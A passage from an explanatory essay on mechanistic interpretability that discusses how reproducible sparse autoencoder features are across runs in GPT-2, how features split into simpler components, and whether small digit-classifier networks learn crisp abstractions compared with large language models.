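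*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from 96 autoencoders for GPT-2. An average feature had a close match in about three quarters of the other dictionaries, under a more lenient matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. Some features were stable, coming back almost every time, while unstable ones almost never did. The unstable features still occupied largely the same region of activation space from run to run. Removing them had a much smaller effect on GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases or grammatical roles, and unstable ones to fragments of words.

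This makes the low overlap less alarming, at least for GPT-2, but a stable feature can still be made up of simpler ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the dictionary of an existing one. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

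Storing "Einstein" whole is sparser, just as storing a whole 8 was sparser than storing two loops. But a small dictionary can miss some information altogether. Leask and colleagues found that many features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer avoid the problem of random starts, because the same weights always give the same eigenvectors (unless two eigenvalues are equal). But this consistency comes from requiring the eigenvectors to be at right angles to each other, so it doesn't make them any closer to the units the network actually uses.

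### Are small networks too small?

Anthropic's researchers noted that they had understood parts of InceptionV1 and of a small transformer, but not the hidden layers of a simple digit classifier. They thought superposition might explain this. They also wondered whether small models are "pathological in some way" and lack "crisp abstractions", in which case digit networks would be a poor guide to larger ones.

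There is some evidence that larger models learn crisper abstractions. A network with 16 neurons in a layer has little capacity to separate a loop from a stem, and little need to, because it can reach 96% accuracy with smeared blobs. In models with billions of parameters, Anthropic found features that respond to the same concept in many languages, such as one for uniqueness, and nothing in the digit networks is comparably abstract. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models had simpler circuits at the same level of ability. However, they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed while adding neurons, so each neuron had fewer connections, which would make circuits simpler even if the abstractions were no crisper.

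Other results don't fit the suggestion that small models lack definite features. If it were true, dictionaries trained repeatedly on the same model should agree less for small models than for large ones, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed more. However, the dictionaries for the smaller models were also smaller, which by itself raises agreement. Small networks can also learn something precise when the task requires it, as Casper's digit network did with its secret rule.

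The task is probably a better explanation than network size, since text, like photographs, contains far too many combinations to store whole. If so, a small network trained on text could have clean abstractions, and the TinyStories model seems to have at least one in how it handles "not". That model is small by current standards, but it has about 2,500 times as many parameters as 3Blue1Brown's digit network, so we can't infer from it how small a network can be and still have clean abstractions.

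A method that looks at single features may also miss what small and large networks have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models of different sizes used similar algorithms but carried them out with different components. Those studies compare language models with one another, so they give no reason to expect that a digit classifier and a language model work alike.

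Digit networks are still useful for testing the methods themselves, since training them many times takes little computing power. Gerasimov and colleagues needed 96 autoencoders to separate GPT-2's stable features from its unstable ones. Doing the same for a digit classifier with 64 neurons would show whether the templates in Anthropic's note appear with every random start.
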